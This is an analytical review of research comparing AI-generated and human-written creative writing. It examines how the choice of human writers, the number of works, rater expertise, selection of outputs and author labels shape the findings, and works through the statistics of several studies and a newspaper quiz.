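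Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed this literature up to June 2026 in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* and found that models exceeded average human performance in most independent comparisons. The effects ranged from about 0.5 to 2.6 on a measure very similar to Cohen's d, which corresponds to a win share of 64% to 97% under the usual bell-curve assumptions. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* is an exception, reporting that models were no more creative on average than diverse samples of people.

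Studies agree more about the extremes. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) tested word associations on a different scale and found that leading models matched the human average. The highest human score was 0.85 and the highest model score 0.83, while the lowest scores were 0.35 for people and 0.69 for models. An employer worried about bad work would therefore choose the model, but one who needed a single outstanding idea and was able to search for the right person would choose a person. Haase and Hanel (2023), an older study listed in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), similarly found that 9.4% of people were more creative than the most creative chatbot it tested.

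Making a model larger does not necessarily close its gap with the top-scoring humans. Zhuo and colleagues gave the word task to 35 models, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores rose with size, but by less and less, both on this task and when the models wrote film synopses. The study did not set out to measure the effects of training methods and instructions, which developers also use to improve models.

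Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people at writing haiku and film synopses, using a computer measure of how widely the ideas in a text range. This time the humans scored higher. The researchers note that these writers probably had advanced skills, whereas the word lists came from the general population. It is therefore unclear from their data whether GPT-4 fell behind because the task was harder, because the people were more skilled, or both.

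Scoring each list alone also misses repetition between lists. In the main comparison, the word "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "elephant" in 60%, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. One GPT-4 list looks inventive, but anyone who reads a hundred of them will see mostly the same objects. A study that shows each rater a single AI work also misses this kind of repetition.

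### Picking the best output

The choice of works can matter as much as the choice of people. In the earlier invented example, the AI's story beats the professional's 24% of the time. If somebody generates ten AI stories, correctly picks the best and enters only that one, the entry's expected quality rises from 1 to about 1.77 and it wins 68% of the time. If the professional also writes ten and submits the best, the AI wins only 11% of the time. This is below 24% because selection removes most of the weak stories on both sides, which leaves the AI fewer lucky wins.

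Testing an AI together with a human editor is reasonable, since many people use AI this way. But the result then partly reflects the editor's work, so the study should report how many outputs the editor discarded.

The human works have been selected too, though people don't usually call it that. The poet chose a published poem from among their drafts, an editor accepted it and, if it is old, readers have remembered it for a century or more while forgetting others. When researchers avoid a poet's best-known works so that readers won't recognise them, as Porter and Machery did, they undo part of that selection. "Poems by Emily Dickinson" could mean the few that often appear in school anthologies or a random draw from her collected works, and a model might beat the random draw but lose to the anthology poems.

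### A few stories and many raters

Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, ran a blind test at a public library in Mortara, northern Italy. Twenty volunteers read three complete stories, one by the novelist Alberto Moravia and two that ChatGPT-4o wrote to imitate its plot and style. Eighteen of the volunteers rated all three from 0 to 10. Moravia's story averaged 6.83, and the AI stories averaged 7.33 and 7.42.

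Farrell used only eighteen raters, but the main problem is that the comparison includes only one Moravia story, which Farrell chose partly for its brevity. More raters would show more precisely how that story compares with the two imitations, but not whether readers would have preferred ChatGPT to another story from the same collection, let alone to Italian short stories in general.

Comparing only a few works gives an imprecise result. Suppose a study compares three human stories with three AI stories, each group drawn at random from a larger set in which quality has a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if we knew each story's quality perfectly, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error (its typical distance from the true difference between the sets) of √(0.5²/3 + 0.5²/3) = 0.41. A 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors, or 0.80, either way.

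Real ratings add noise. With *k* stories per side and *n* raters per story, the interval becomes:

±1.96 × √[2 × (item variance + rating variance ÷ *n*) ÷ *k*]

More raters shrink only the rating variance. The item variance stays until somebody adds stories. If individual ratings of the same story have a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula gives these intervals:

| Stories per side | Raters per story | 95% interval |
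|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | ±1.10 |
| 3 | 100 | ±0.84 |
| 3 | 10,000 | ±0.80 |
| 30 | 10 | ±0.35 |

Three stories with 100 raters each and thirty stories with ten raters each both require 300 ratings per side, but the thirty stories give an interval less than half as wide. With three stories per side, no number of raters would be enough to detect the half-point difference between the invented AI and the professionals. These intervals are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if we already knew how much stories vary. Estimating that from the six stories would widen the narrowest possible interval from ±0.80 to about ±1.13.

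The number of works doesn't matter if the claim is only about the stories in the test. A publisher choosing between two manuscripts needs many readers but no more manuscripts. When a title or headline refers to "AI stories" and "human stories" in general, the number of works limits the evidence, just as the number of patients limits a drug trial. Appel and colleagues' 200 stories with about two readers each are a much better basis for such a claim, even though two ratings are too few to judge any single story well.

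### The New York Times quiz

On March 9, 2026, The New York Times published "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans? Take Our Quiz" by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson (Tures, *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*). Readers chose the passage they preferred in each of five pairs of short passages, one by a well-known author and the other by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI's passages.

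With 86,000 readers, the margin of error on a figure of 54% is about a third of a percentage point, which makes the result look very secure. That margin covers only the choice of readers, and it assumes a random sample, whereas these people had decided to take a newspaper quiz. It ignores the fact that there were five pairs. A post on the forum LessWrong, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, gives the result for each:

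| Human passage | Share choosing the AI's |
|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

The AI clearly beat Sagan, tied with McCarthy and lost to the other three. Its average share is 51.2%, but it would be 47.8% without the Sagan pair and 48.2% if that pair had come out even. A different paragraph by Sagan could therefore have changed the overall winner. The average differs from the reported 54%, which SmarterX describes as a share of readers. That figure may count people who chose the AI in most of their pairs, or the two sets of figures may come from different days.

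If we treat the five pairs as a random sample of the pairs the newspaper might have used, the standard deviation of 8 points among the five shares gives a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 61% for their average. This estimate is rough because there are only five shares and one is an outlier, but the interval is about thirty times as wide as the one based on the number of readers. The quiz is consistent with a modest preference for either AI or human work.

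The writers in the quiz are far above any ordinary professional standard, but the passages are not what made them famous. The human excerpts run from 50 to 67 words as reproduced in the LessWrong post. Mantel wrote her excerpt for readers who had already spent many pages with its characters. Claude received the human excerpt and a request to "craft its own version using its own voice", so it could write something complete at that length, with the excerpt as a guide. The post also prints Bishop's poem as a paragraph, and if quiz-takers saw it that way, they judged it without its line breaks.

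Critics of the quiz focused on how short its passages were. According to SmarterX, the writer Ben Mauk objected that judging individual paragraphs is not how literature works. FlowingData (2026) says longer passages "would probably favor human writers, for now", because short ones require no sustained coherence. That is plausible, but the quiz didn't test it. *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate* (Cooperman, 2026) describes experiments with the same limitation, which used fiction excerpts by graduates of top writing programs. Farrell's library visitors read whole stories of 1,300 to 1,800 words and still rated ChatGPT-4o's slightly above Moravia's. This is some reason to doubt that length alone would reverse the result, but the evidence is weak because the test included only one human story.

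## Who does the rating: lay readers and experts

Newspaper readers judged Claude against Hilary Mantel, and library visitors judged ChatGPT against Moravia. Editors or novelists might have ranked the same passages differently. Expert raters tend to prefer the human writing, but most studies that used them also chose stronger human writers, so it is hard to tell whether the raters or the writers explain the result.

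### Studies that disagree

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) examines six studies that compared AI and human literary writing and reached conflicting results. The six are Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, *Art or Artifice?* (2024), *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), and studies by Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2025), Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), and Chhun and colleagues (2024).

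| Study | Human writers | Raters | Did the AI do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco, Rello and Gonzalo | Average writers | Average readers | Yes |
| Porter and Machery | Famous poets | Average readers | Yes |
| Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams | Writing students | Writing students | Roughly equal |
| Chhun and colleagues | Average writers | A language model | Equal |
| *Art or Artifice?* | Professional writers | Literary experts | No |
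| *Pron vs Prompt* | A professional novelist | Literary experts | No |

The one clear AI win in fiction came from BART-large, a far smaller and older model than GPT-4. Marco, Rello and Gonzalo used it to write film synopses of about 80 words and compared them with human synopses from Wikipedia and a film database. Master's students in international business preferred the AI synopses in 58% of comparisons.

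GPT-4 did much worse when experts were the raters. For *Pron vs Prompt*, GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron wrote 600-word synopses of imaginary films, and six editors, scholars and writing teachers preferred GPT-4's work in 13% of comparisons. *Art or Artifice?* compared twelve stories from The New Yorker with stories that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote from one-sentence plots. Creative writing professors, literary agents and trained authors judged each story on fourteen yes-or-no tests of creativity. The AI stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the New Yorker stories, according to the summary in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026). By Marco and colleagues' count, these experts preferred the AI story in about 2% of comparisons.

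The strength of the AI doesn't explain this pattern, because the weaker model did better. But the human writers went from average to professional as the raters went from business students to literary experts. In four of the six rows, the writers and raters have a similar level of skill. Only Porter and Machery had ordinary readers rate the work of famous writers, and no study on the list had experts rate the work of average writers. The AI may have lost because the human writers were better, because the raters were harder to please, or both.

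Whether AI and human writing come out "roughly equal" also depends on which AI models are counted. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams collected five human stories and sixty from twelve models, all written in response to a prompt for an epic fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. GPT-4 outscored the humans on most of the ten qualities that the students rated, though the humans scored higher on humour and originality. Across all twelve models, some of them small and weak, the students preferred the AI story in only 23% of comparisons.

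### The same texts in front of two panels

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, avoided this problem by giving the same texts to two panels. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest American degree in creative writing, at programmes such as Iowa, Columbia and New York University. The lay panel in the March 2026 version was 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Both panels rated the texts blind.

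The texts were excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of fifty acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Human writers and AI models worked from the same brief: twenty sample passages by the author, a description of their style, and a summary of a real passage to recreate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, wrote from this brief alone.

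For each of thirty living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on that author's books. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn each summary back into its passage. The training data excluded the passage the model would later have to recreate.

Three experts and about twenty lay readers chose the better-written excerpt in each pair, where one was written by a human and the other by AI. The table gives the results for writing quality. Kappa measures agreement within each panel, as before.

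| AI excerpts | Panel | Odds ratio | AI win share | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | Lay readers | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | Lay readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

When both panels judged the same texts, the prompted models' win share was 30 percentage points higher with lay readers, who preferred the AI texts, than with experts, who preferred the human ones. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, which won 62% of the lay readers' comparisons and 19% of the experts'. The choice of raters can therefore change a result as much as the choice of human writers. Fine-tuning raised the AI's win share with both panels, but more with the experts, which narrowed the gap to 12 points. This smaller gap became statistically significant only after Chakrabarty and colleagues enlarged the lay panel.

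Carelessness alone would not explain why the lay readers chose the AI's writing 57% of the time. Somebody who clicks at random picks the AI half the time, so adding random clicks to the experts' choices would move the AI's share from 27% towards 50% but not past it. Some lay readers must therefore have preferred the AI's writing. Others may still have been careless, since they earned about $15 an hour while the experts earned $75 for every ten quality comparisons, and the lay readers' agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08. The researchers did exclude people who spent less than thirty seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the required explanations.

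The lay readers often disagreed, though, about which AI excerpts they preferred, and their 70% is an average over those differing choices. The kappas for the fine-tuned models imply that two lay readers would choose the same excerpt in about 63% of pairs, compared with about 84% for two experts.

### What an odds ratio of 1.87 means

Odds of 1.87 to one would normally mean a win share of 65%, but the experts chose the fine-tuned AI excerpt only 58% of the time. The difference comes from how Chakrabarty and colleagues set up their calculation. They enter every judgement twice, once for the AI excerpt and once for the human one, and record each time whether the rater chose it. If the AI's win share is *p*, the odds that a rater chooses the AI excerpt are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the odds that a rater chooses the human excerpt are (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. The reported figure divides one by the other:

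odds ratio = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]²

The odds ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds of winning. For the experts and the fine-tuned models, the square root of 1.87 gives odds of 1.37, which is a win share of 1.37 ÷ 2.37, or 58%. This matches the win share that the paper reports separately. For the prompted models, the relation is only approximate because the published ratio averages three models. The same calculation with 0.13 gives 26.5%, while the actual average is 27.3%.

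Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts as having "six- to eight-fold preferences for human excerpts" over those from prompted AI. On quality, the experts chose the human excerpt 2.7 times as often as the AI's, a strong preference but much smaller than "eight-fold" suggests.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a related paper on the same 28 writers, gives different percentages. Experts preferred human writing to prompted AI in 82.7% of pairs, and fine-tuned AI to human writing in 62%. These figures count only the majority verdict of the three experts on each pair. Counting each expert's choice separately gives 73% and 58%. Majority voting usually makes a preference look stronger, because a two-to-one split counts the same as a unanimous verdict.

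### Imitators and judges

The 28 writers on the expert panel wrote the human excerpts as imitations of authors such as Han Kang and Rushdie, for $75 each and with no time limit. The researchers left out the famous authors' own passages because raters might have recognised them or found them online. The study therefore shows how well a model imitates Rushdie compared with a talented young writer, but not whether readers would choose the model over Rushdie himself or over the young writers' work in their own voices.

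The fine-tuned models also had advantages the writers lacked. They were trained on an author's collected works, which averaged 583 times as much text as the brief. The researchers generated a new excerpt if one left out part of the required content, and then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips. They describe no such correction for the human excerpts, and one they reprint misspells "fantasizing" as "fanatasizing". A publisher would correct both human and AI writing, so this difference could have favoured the AI in a close comparison.

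On quality, the experts preferred fine-tuned AI to human writing by a narrow margin. The paper's 95% interval for the share of their choices that went to fine-tuned AI runs from 52% to 64%. That interval accounts for each expert judging many pairs, but not for three experts judging the same pair. Because the experts agreed so often, their 270 judgements of 90 pairs carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. A rough correction widens the interval to between 49% and 67%, which just includes an even split. Accounting for the 90 pairs containing only 30 different AI excerpts would widen it further. After the same rough correction, the intervals for the experts' preference for human writing over prompted AI and for both of the lay panel's preferences for AI still clearly exclude an even split.

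The same small group wrote the human excerpts and served as the expert judges, though no writer judged their own excerpt. The experts were therefore judging people with much the same training as themselves. If MFA programmes teach a particular way of writing, these judges would be more likely than most to appreciate it.

### What the AI detector adds

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely it is that an AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. With prompted AI, experts were less likely to choose an excerpt that had a high Pangram score, but lay readers were not. With fine-tuned AI, a high score no longer made experts less likely to choose an excerpt. The researchers conclude that the experts disliked AI mannerisms that fine-tuning removes.

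That may well be right, but the Pangram scores are weak evidence for it. Pangram gave most human excerpts a score near 0 and most prompted AI excerpts a score near 1, so its score almost duplicates the true source. Moving from the lowest to the highest score changed the log-odds of experts choosing an excerpt for quality by −2.01, and moving from a human excerpt to a prompted AI one changed them by −2.02. The detector analysis therefore mostly repeats the finding that the experts preferred the human excerpts. After fine-tuning, only about one AI excerpt in thirty had a high score, too few to tell whether the experts would still have penalised high-scoring texts.

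To measure clichés, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 list possible ones in each excerpt and kept only those that two researchers independently accepted. For the prompted models, clichés accounted for 16% of the link between Pangram scores and the experts' choices, and adding two other measures of style raised this to 25%. Most of what the experts disliked about these excerpts therefore remains unidentified.

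### A different weight for each quality

Two readers can notice the same things in a story and still rank it differently because they care about different qualities. Marco and colleagues express this as a formula for how much reader *j* values a text:

*U*ⱼ = sum over all features of (weight that reader *j* gives the feature × the text's score on it)

As an invented example, suppose two stories are scored only on ease of reading and range of themes. The AI's story scores 8 for ease and 3 for themes, and the human's scores 4 for ease and 8 for themes.

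| Reader's weights | AI story | Human story |
|---|---|---|
| Ease 0.7, themes 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Ease 0.3, themes 0.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

The readers agree on every score but prefer different stories because they weight the criteria differently. Anyone who puts more than about 56% of the weight on ease of reading will choose the AI's story. The average rating from a mixed panel therefore depends mainly on how many readers of each kind the researchers recruited.

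To look for such weights in real data, Marco and colleagues combined five collections with 1,471 stories and 101 raters. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each rater, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict which of two stories that rater had scored higher. The random forests worked better than a simpler model closer to the weighted sum, which suggests that the features interact. For example, whether long sentences improve a story may depend on its other features.

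They then grouped the raters by the features that best predicted their choices, without using any information about who the raters were. This produced two profiles. "Surface-focused" readers, mostly lay, responded to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. "Holistic" readers, mostly experts, responded more to the range of themes, sentence rhythm, the variety of rhetorical devices and shifts in feeling. In *Pron vs Prompt*, for example, Pron's synopses had an average sentiment score of 0.05, close to neutral, while GPT-4's were much more positive, averaging 0.78, and varied less.

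The profiles are plausible and fit the reasons raters gave Chakrabarty and Dhillon for their choices. But the evidence for them has the same weakness as the list of conflicting studies, because the groups read different texts. Business students read 80-word synopses by a small model, and critics read GPT-4 alongside professionals, so a difference between the groups could come from the texts. If critics preferred Pron for a reason that none of the 17 features captures, features that merely distinguish Pron from GPT-4 would still look important. The writing students provide better evidence because they all judged stories about the pterodactyl fight but were divided between the two profiles.

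### When translators checked the translations

An earlier dispute about AI parity in translation also depended on who did the rating, though raters there could check more of the work against an original. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched human translators. Bilingual crowd workers had scored its output one sentence at a time, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translations.

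In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave human and machine translations from the same test to professional translators, who compared some as single sentences and others as whole articles. When judging accuracy, the translators had no significant preference on single sentences but preferred the human translations on whole articles. They rated the human versions more fluent in both cases. The results differed partly because some errors are invisible within a single sentence. If a translated article calls a company by one name in its first paragraph and another in its third, each sentence may look fine alone.

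In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral and colleagues (2018) found that professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-experts did, and agreed with each other more. These findings show that a claim of parity can depend on raters who miss errors, and on a test that keeps even capable raters from seeing them. They don't show how well AI translates now, because the systems involved are long out of date.

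### Sharper perception or different taste

Experts in fiction may likewise notice faults that lay readers miss, and the reasons they gave were often specific. In one prompted excerpt, GPT-4o imitated the novelist Tony Tulathimutte and compared several weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three experts who read it preferred the human excerpt. Two complained about the noodle image, and the third objected to reactions that "unspooled in unrelenting technicolor" and asked why technicolor would unspool. A reader who missed the mixed metaphor might well agree with the complaint once someone pointed it out.

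But agreement among experts does not prove that they see more than lay readers. People who attend similar workshops also learn similar preferences, which would produce a high kappa too. The experts' descriptions of a text also depended on what they compared it with. In the contest with prompted GPT-4o, one expert praised the human imitation of Tulathimutte for its restraint. The same excerpt lost three to nothing against the fine-tuned model, and an expert in that contest called it "very distant and expository".

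Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that lay readers mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that one excerpt was "easier to follow". These are real qualities of a text, and they are close to the coherence, fluency and effectiveness that the researchers had told raters on screen to consider, so it would be odd to call the lay readers mistaken for rewarding fluent writing.

In an interview with the University of Michigan School of Information, UMSI News' *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon said the experts had objected to prose that spelled out the characters' feelings, relied on worn metaphors and had "a smoothness that did not feel earned". Clarity and flow mattered more to the lay readers. Both groups may well have noticed the smoothness but differed in whether they liked it. The lay panel's win share for prompted AI also suggests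 this, because lay readers would have split evenly if they had seen no difference.

A less flattering explanation is that writers want human writing to win, and they have a financial reason to. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text at $81, compared with $25,000 for the same amount from one of the study's writers. In a blind test, however, a professional stake can affect a choice only if the rater guesses the source. The same writers chose the fine-tuned AI 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for closeness to the author's style, so professional interest did not decide their choices when the text gave few clues to its source. It may have influenced their choices on the prompted excerpts, if experts recognised those as AI.

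The writers' stake in the result became more visible after the researchers revealed the sources. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers, many of whom said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to value writing for the process and the writer's intention instead of the quality of the text. That view is defensible, but they adopted it after they had favored the AI excerpts in blind comparisons, so it is not independent evidence about the excerpts.

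The evidence suggests that experts and lay readers disagree partly because experts notice more and partly because their tastes differ, but nobody has measured how much each matters. Researchers could measure this by showing lay readers the experts' comments on a pair and asking them to choose again. Those who changed their minds had probably missed something, though some might be deferring to the experts. If readers saw the problem with the noodle and still preferred the excerpt, their taste differs from the experts'. Chakrabarty and colleagues already have written comments from both panels, so the experiment would be cheap to run.

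### How much expert judgement should count

The overall winner depends on how much weight each panel gets. Pooling all quality judgements of the prompted excerpts gives the AI a win share of 53%, because lay readers made 2,850 of the 3,300 judgements. Weighting the two panels equally lowers that share to 42%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned AI won on quality for 28 of 30 authors, but this result depends heavily on lay readers, who made 63 of the 72 judgements for each author.

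Expert judgement should count for more where experts can point to an error that others can verify, such as a mistranslated sentence or a wrong dose, because the error can do harm even if lay readers miss it. Experts are also better placed to judge whether work meets a professional standard, such as whether a literary magazine would accept a story. MFA writers are only one kind of expert, though. Most of this panel were early in their careers, and experienced editors might have chosen differently.

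The experts' greater agreement doesn't help predict what people will enjoy or buy if the experts' taste is unusual. The lay panel is the better guide, but an imperfect one. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe college-educated general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, but they selected their panel by education, birthplace and record on Prolific, not by whether the panelists buy literary fiction. A publisher of Han Kang would learn more from a few hundred people who had bought one of her novels.

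## How a source label changes ratings

People who buy a novel usually know who wrote it, unlike readers in a blind test. Porter and Machery's readers scored poems about half a standard deviation lower when told that an AI had written them. Other researchers have tested for this effect in stories, jokes, paintings and scientific papers, with results ranging from a clear drop in ratings to no difference.

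### Crossing the true source with the stated source

Researchers separate the label's effect from the text's by varying both. They show some readers the AI's story labelled "AI" and others the same story labelled "human", and do the same with the human story. They then measure the text's effect by comparing the two stories' ratings, averaged over the labels, and the label's effect by comparing the two labels' ratings, averaged over the stories.

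In a pairwise comparison, readers see both works at once, so the labels are either both true or both reversed. Let *t* be the number of percentage points that the AI's text adds to its win share, starting from an even split of 50%. Let *l* be the number that a "human" label adds and an "AI" label takes away. If the two effects simply add up, the AI's win share is:

with true labels: 50 + *t* − *l*

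with reversed labels: 50 + *t* + *l*

Half the difference between these shares is *l*, and their average is 50 + *t*. The share in a blind group should also be 50 + *t*, so researchers can use a blind group to check the assumption.

### GPT-4 and Raymond Queneau

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used this design with *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. They picked thirty exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a version in Cockney and one without the letter "e". They gave GPT-4 Queneau's plainest version and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction, and kept whatever it produced.

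Each of 556 people then compared five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the named style. One group saw the passages labeled only A and B, and their task never mentioned AI. The other two groups saw true or reversed labels.

| Labels shown | GPT-4's win share |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True | 47.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% |

The labels shifted GPT-4's win share by 13.7 points (61.5% versus 47.8%), more than twice the 5.3 points by which it beat an even split in the blind group. A reporter with the blind result could write that readers chose GPT-4 over Queneau. With true labels on the same texts, the accurate report would be that readers had no clear preference, since 47.8% is within the margin of error of 50%.

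Comparing 13.7 with 5.3 overstates the label's importance, though, because 13.7 is the full difference between two labels and 5.3 is only the distance from 50%. The formulas above put both effects on the same scale. The average of 47.8% and 61.5% is about 54.7%, so the text adds 4.7 points, and the label adds or subtracts half of 13.7, or about 6.9. The blind share of 55.3% is within a point of the predicted 54.7%, so treating the effects as additive works well here. By the same formulas, the label outweighs the text only if the AI's share with true labels is below 50%. The 95% interval for that share runs from 44.6% to 51.0%, so the label may matter no more than the text.

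Some of the effect may also come from Queneau's name. The labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", which contrasted a famous author with a product. Haverals and Martin tried more neutral wording, but only with AI judges.

Labels may have less influence when readers can check the work against a rule. In the exercise that bans the letter "e", GPT-4's text used it nine times. When the labels were true, 12 of 31 people chose this version, and when it was labeled "human", 6 of 33 did. With so few people, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the "human" label helped a text that visibly broke the rule.

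### Did AI stories win "until" readers learned the source?

Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or Not* (2026) varied the true source and the stated source of short stories independently, and had readers rate single stories instead of comparing pairs. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Before the rating, the researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026), which wrongly says that every participant read all six. Readers also gave higher scores to stories they believed a person had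 written, whatever the real source.

Some press coverage presented these two findings as a sequence. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, wrote that ChatGPT's stories tended to get better scores from readers, "at least until they learned who actually wrote them". But in the rating experiment, each person saw a label before rating a single story, and there was no blind group. ChatGPT's lead is an average over people who were told the truth about the source and people who weren't.

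The 6% and 8% averages cannot show whether ChatGPT's stories would still have led if every label had been true, because that depends on whether the text affected ratings more than the label did. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reflected the study's design more closely when it reported that readers gave their highest ratings to AI stories falsely labelled "human". That combination would receive the highest ratings whenever readers favour both ChatGPT's text and a human byline.

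The experiment used only three stories on each side, so it is better evidence about labels than about AI and human fiction in general. The same stories appeared under both labels, so one unusually good story can't create a label effect. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which readers also rated a story lower when told that an AI had written it, whether or not that was true.

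To test whether ratings change once people learn the source, an experiment has to collect ratings before and after revealing it. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 users of a Japanese crowdsourcing site to read texts such as a diary entry, a news report or an apology, and to rate the author. They then told participants that an AI had written or edited a certain percentage of the text, and repeated the questions. GPT-4o had actually written all of it. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, most sharply for social and personal writing. Because participants rated the author, these results don't show that they thought less of the text. Repeating a question right after the disclosure may also prompt people to change their answer.

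### Sixteen experiments on the AI label

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) tested the label on a much larger scale, with 27,491 participants in sixteen experiments between March 2023 and June 2024. Each participant was told that either an AI or a person had written a poem or story, then read it. Both groups read the same texts. The AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. For a text that would otherwise score 5 out of 7, that is about 0.3 points.

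The team's online appendix gives results for individual experiments. In the earliest, 1,342 people rated ChatGPT's poems, and the correlation between the AI label and the ratings was −0.09 for creativity and −0.07 for both quality and enjoyment. When two groups are about equal in size, a correlation *r* converts to Cohen's d as follows:

d = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

This gives drops of 0.18 and 0.14 standard deviations, which are small by the usual thresholds.

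In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the AI texts with five winning stories from a Writer's Digest short-story competition. The AI label lowered these stories' appeal by 0.393 points. Telling readers that a person had written the story with the help of an AI lowered it by 0.390, so crediting a human as the main author made almost no difference.

In most of the other experiments, the researchers tried to shrink or increase the penalty, but nothing they tried did so reliably. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment but not when the researchers repeated it. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger once and had no significant effect in two later attempts. With this many experiments and outcomes, a few such results will appear by chance, and repeating the experiments was a good way to catch them.

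Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to perceived authenticity. In every experiment that measured authenticity, readers rated the text as less authentic under the AI label. Once the analysis held authenticity ratings constant, the label no longer significantly lowered evaluations. This pattern, called mediation, is what we would expect if the label makes a text seem less authentic and readers like it less as a result. But readers gave both ratings after seeing the label, so a general dislike of the text could have lowered its authenticity rating too. In some experiments, perceived effort or how well the author seemed to understand human feelings explained the drop equally well. To show that authenticity is the cause, an experiment would have to change how authentic the text seems while keeping the AI label the same.

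The team also combined the results of its experiments in a meta-analysis, which gives a precise estimate of how American users of Prolific react to short texts, nearly all of them written by ChatGPT. But it leaves out other researchers' experiments, including some that found no penalty. In an interview for Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), Raj said the study "does not speak to the quality of AI-generated creative goods at all".

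### Experiments that found little or no effect

An earlier paper by the same team, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), reported that the AI label had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories. The appendix to the later work suggests that results may have changed between experiments because AI writing improved or the novelty of ChatGPT faded.

The more recent *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that changing or removing the author's name made no statistically significant difference to story ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote two summer stories of about 200 words, and 254 Americans each read one. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 under a human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author line.

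The gap between the human and AI labels is d = 0.14, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45. That range includes both zero and the penalties in Raj and colleagues' experiments. With about 80 readers per label, a study would miss a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small effects, so their result is inconclusive and doesn't contradict the others.

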